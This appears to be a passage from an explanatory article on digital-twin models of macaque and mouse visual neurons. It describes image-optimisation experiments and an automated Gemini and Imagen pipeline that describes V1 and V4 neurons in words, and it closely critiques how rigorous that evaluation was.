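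### A network that stands in for the neuron

A digital twin removes this limit. Researchers show an animal several thousand images, record the responses, and train a network to predict each neuron's response from the image. They can then run as many images as they like through the network. In outline, the predicted response to an image x is

N(w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x))

This model resembles the one behind the spike-triggered average, except that the weights apply to features of the image instead of its pixels. Another network, already trained to classify photographs, computes the features f₁ to fₙ, so the recordings are needed mainly to fit the weights. If some of the features respond to eyes, the model can describe a neuron that responds to an eye in several positions, which a weighted sum of pixels cannot do.

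Karantzas and colleagues built twins for V1, the macaque's primary visual cortex, and V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to curves, textures and combinations of colours. They tested the twins on photographs left out of the training, and kept a neuron only if the predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with its average recorded responses. Although a correlation of 0.4 accounts for just 16% of the variation, only 205 of 394 neurons in V4 passed, so results from the V4 twin apply to about half of the neurons recorded there. Karantzas and colleagues report that 98% of V1 neurons passed, while Lad and colleagues, who used the same data, report 84%.

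### Images made for living neurons

A twin also provides a gradient, so activation maximisation works on it as on any network. But an image that excites the twin may not excite the neuron, because networks can fail on images unlike their training data. Two research groups tested in 2019 whether such images excite the real neurons in animals.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed 5,000 photographs to each of five mice on the first day and recorded from more than 2,000 V1 neurons per mouse. Overnight they trained a twin and optimised an image for each of 150 neurons that responded reliably and whose responses the twin predicted reasonably well. Over the following days they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same neurons.

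Of the 750 neurons in the five mice, 569 responded more strongly to their optimised image than to the best image from a linear model. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, and 10 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's image. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their optimised image than to the best Gabor pattern, and 114 responded more strongly to it than to the best of 5,000 new photographs cropped to the same area. The optimised images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, so even in V1 the usual description of neurons as responding best to striped Gabor patterns was incomplete, at least for mice.

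Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used the same approach in macaque V4. Their optimised images pushed activity at chosen recording sites beyond the levels natural images produced. The researchers could also control the sites in a population independently of one another, though not perfectly. This control doesn't require anyone to know what the images show.

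A third group, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), worked without a twin. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, they recorded from six macaques' inferotemporal cortex, an area beyond V4 where some neurons respond to faces or bodies. They searched the input codes of an image generator that other researchers had already used to make images for artificial units. They could not compute a gradient for a living neuron, so they changed the codes by trial and selection. Each round began with 40 images. They kept the ten that produced the most spikes and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly changing the codes. An experiment ran for up to 250 rounds, or one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep its gaze still.

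Responses to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them.

People still had to work out what the evolved images showed. Those evolved for one neuron repeatedly contained a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. The researchers then tested the neuron on 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that excited it most showed a monkey's head and torso. These photographs made the evolved images much easier to interpret, as photographs had for people studying artificial units. For another site, Ponce and colleagues could say only that the image was "not inconsistent with a mammalian body". Other images did not fit any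 clear category.

The generator also limits which images can evolve. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes macaque experiments that ran two searches at once for the same neuron, each with a different generator. A feature that appears in only one of the two final images may come from the generator rather than the neuron.

Later experiments in living animals have supported the twins. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, tested optimised images on 55 neurons in one macaque. The images excited their target neurons more than the best matching crops from 5,000 photographs did. The journal eLife judged the evidence generally solid but asked for more controls, including for how far the results depend on modelling choices. In mice, *Functional bipartite invariance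 in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports tests of varied images synthesised to excite a neuron without copying its best image. Synthetic control images that were closer to the best image pixel by pixel produced only 55% as much response, so the twin had identified which changes matter to the neuron.

### Photographs into words, and words into pictures

None of these experiments produced a description in words. Lad and colleagues automated that step for 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, using twins of both areas. The procedure runs once for each neuron:

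1. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that accepts images, writes a long paragraph about each photograph, detailed enough for someone to recreate the picture from it.
2. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and software picks out the 15 with the strongest responses and the 15 with the weakest.
3. Gemini reads the captions of the 15 strongest and writes a hypothesis about what excites the neuron, including what can vary without affecting the response. It does the same for the 15 weakest.
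4. Gemini turns each hypothesis into 15 different prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 makes a picture from each.
5. Software rotates, shifts and resizes each picture, and keeps the version to which the twin predicts the strongest response (or the weakest, for a hypothesis about suppression).
6. The software ranks this response among those to the 1.2 million photographs.

The images that evoke the weakest responses are informative because many neurons fire steadily even when the screen is plain grey. Karantzas and colleagues found that particular features reduce this activity, and that the photographs with the weakest responses resemble one another about as much as those with the strongest. Neurons that stay almost silent for most photographs have little activity to suppress, so Lad and colleagues wrote suppressive hypotheses for only 343 neurons in V1 and 166 in V4.

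Captioning each photograph separately can lose what the photographs have in common, as it may for the high-low frequency detectors. Lad and colleagues accept this risk because current models compare many texts more reliably than many images. They tried to reduce it by asking for exhaustive captions and for hypotheses in concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight" instead of "an eye". As a weak check, they generated pictures from the captions and found that these resembled the original photographs more than they resembled random ones.

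People wrote the prompts and refined them on a few V4 neurons set aside for the purpose. The software then produced 1,152 hypotheses without anyone interpreting a neuron's images. The table shows how often the generated pictures reached the extremes of a neuron's range, compared with random photographs rotated, shifted and resized in the same way.

| Area and hypothesis | In the most extreme 5% | Random photographs | In the most extreme 1% | Random photographs |
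|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, excitation | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppression | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The V1 hypotheses mentioned edges, contrast and the spacing of stripes, although the prompts contained nothing about what V1 neurons prefer. Lad and colleagues treat this as a check on the method, since physiologists already knew these properties. They say the V4 descriptions did not reveal new kinds of selectivity either.

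Descriptions of what suppresses a V1 neuron tend to work either very well or hardly at all, a split that the low figure for suppression in V1 doesn't show. About 60% of the neurons went below the 10th percentile, and four fifths of those also went below the 1st, the same proportion as in V4.

### What returns when words become pictures

Lad and colleagues also measured how much information is lost between the photographs and the words. They represented each neuron by eight of its most exciting photographs, then by the captions, by the hypothesis, and by the pictures generated from the hypothesis. Other networks converted each of these into a list of numbers. For every pair of neurons, they calculated the similarity between the two lists, and they correlated these similarities with those between the twin's responses to the two neurons' photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean that a representation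 preserves all the relations between neurons.

| What represents the neuron | Correlation in V4 | Correlation in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Hypothesis | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Pictures generated from the hypothesis | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| The twin's responses to the generated pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

In both areas, the generated pictures matched the neurons better than the words that produced them, even though the image generator has no information about the neuron except those words. The generator can't restore a detail that the hypothesis left out, but it adds general knowledge of what the described things look like. For example, if one neuron's hypothesis mentions a wet black pupil and another's a polished dark marble, a program that compares texts may rate them as quite different, although pictures of them look alike. Part of the apparent loss therefore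 probably comes from how the software compares texts, rather than from information missing from the words.

In V4 the generated pictures still reach only 0.43, compared with 0.52 for the photographs. In V1 the largest drop, from 0.51 to 0.23, is between the captions and the hypothesis. Gemini evidently lost much of the captions' useful information about V1 neurons when it summarised them.

### How demanding the test was

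No monkey saw the generated pictures, and every response in the results is the twin's prediction. Lad and colleagues say that testing the pictures in animals is an essential next step. The experiments with optimised images give good reason to trust twins' predictions of excitation, but there is less evidence about suppression. Karantzas and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested whether images predicted to suppress a neuron actually do. They checked this using ordinary photographs that the monkeys had seen. In neurons with steady background activity, the photograph with the lowest predicted response tended to push the recorded activity below its usual level.

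The results also depend on how many pictures each neuron had and which of them counted. Lad and colleagues describe their main results in one place as those of each neuron's best picture, and in another as medians. Success is much easier if the best of 15 counts. Even without rotating them, the chance that at least one of 15 random photographs falls in a neuron's top 5% is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The reported figure for random photographs in V4 is 8.8%, so they can't have been scored by the best of 15.

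If both figures are medians, the typical generated picture excites the neuron strongly, and the result is better than the best-picture account implies. If only the generated pictures had 15 chances, the comparison is unfair. Even then, the descriptions would contain real information about V4 neurons, because the probability that at least one of 15 random photographs reaches the top 1% is only 14%. If the rotations and shifts were worth two extra photographs for each original, that probability would rise to 36%, against 84.4% for the generated pictures. However, the true margin over chance is uncertain.

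The rotation creates a different problem in V1. Lad and colleagues allowed any angle because the image generator cannot match a neuron's preferred orientation. But that orientation is one of the main properties of a V1 neuron, and allowing any angle means the test no longer checks it. The description "vertical edge" would pass for a neuron that prefers horizontal edges, because the software rotates the image until it fits.

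The control makes this worse because it used random photographs rather than pictures made from other neurons' descriptions. Many V1 neurons respond to edges or stripes, so pictures made from one description, such as "sharp parallel stripes", might have excited a large share of them. The researchers who steered language models with sparse autoencoder features ruled out this kind of explanation by substituting other features' directions. Swapping descriptions between neurons would do the same here and would take little extra work.

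Like CoSy, the test can pass a description that is too narrow. For one V4 neuron, the hypothesis correctly identified an eye-like shape, but the generated pictures did not reflect that the background colour made no difference to the neuron's response. The threshold is also lenient, since 60,000 photographs fall in the top 5% and the hypothesis came from just 15 of them.

Finally, the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the network inside the V4 twin overlap heavily with ImageNet, which also supplied the photographs. Things that are common in ImageNet are easy for these systems to describe, draw or detect, which may raise the scores. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because the random photographs went through the same twin and did far worse. But the descriptions may fail on images unlike those in ImageNet, such as scientific images or art.

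### Where words fail in V1

Lad and colleagues offer two possible reasons why suppression in V1 was hard to describe. Many different patterns may suppress the same neuron, so a single description covers only some of them. Alternatively, language, or the models that use it, may be unable to specify properties such as the exact spacing of stripes. But they add that if imprecision were the problem, excitation should be harder to describe than suppression, because an imprecise picture is more likely to miss the narrow range of patterns that excite a neuron than the broad range that suppresses it. They found the opposite, so the first explanation fits the results better, though nobody has tested it directly.

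A simulation by Karantzas and colleagues shows how a verbal description can miss even a simple pattern. They modelled a simple cell with a Gabor filter and searched for the photographs that excited it most and least. Both sets had stripes at the same angle, but the bright and dark stripes were in different positions. A caption would probably describe the two sets in much the same words, although the difference is just a change in the phase φ of the Gabor function. For a simulated complex cell, which responds to the stripes wherever they fall, the weakest photographs had nothing in common. The real V1 neurons were less regular than either model, and their weakest images also differed from their strongest in angle, stripe spacing and texture.

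No formula like the Gabor function describes V4 neurons, so words are more useful there. Another option is to simplify the twin. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports on work by Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), who alternated between recording from V4 and training a model on the results. They then looked for much smaller networks that still predict the neurons' responses. Researchers could study a small enough network through its weights, as they did with the curve detectors.
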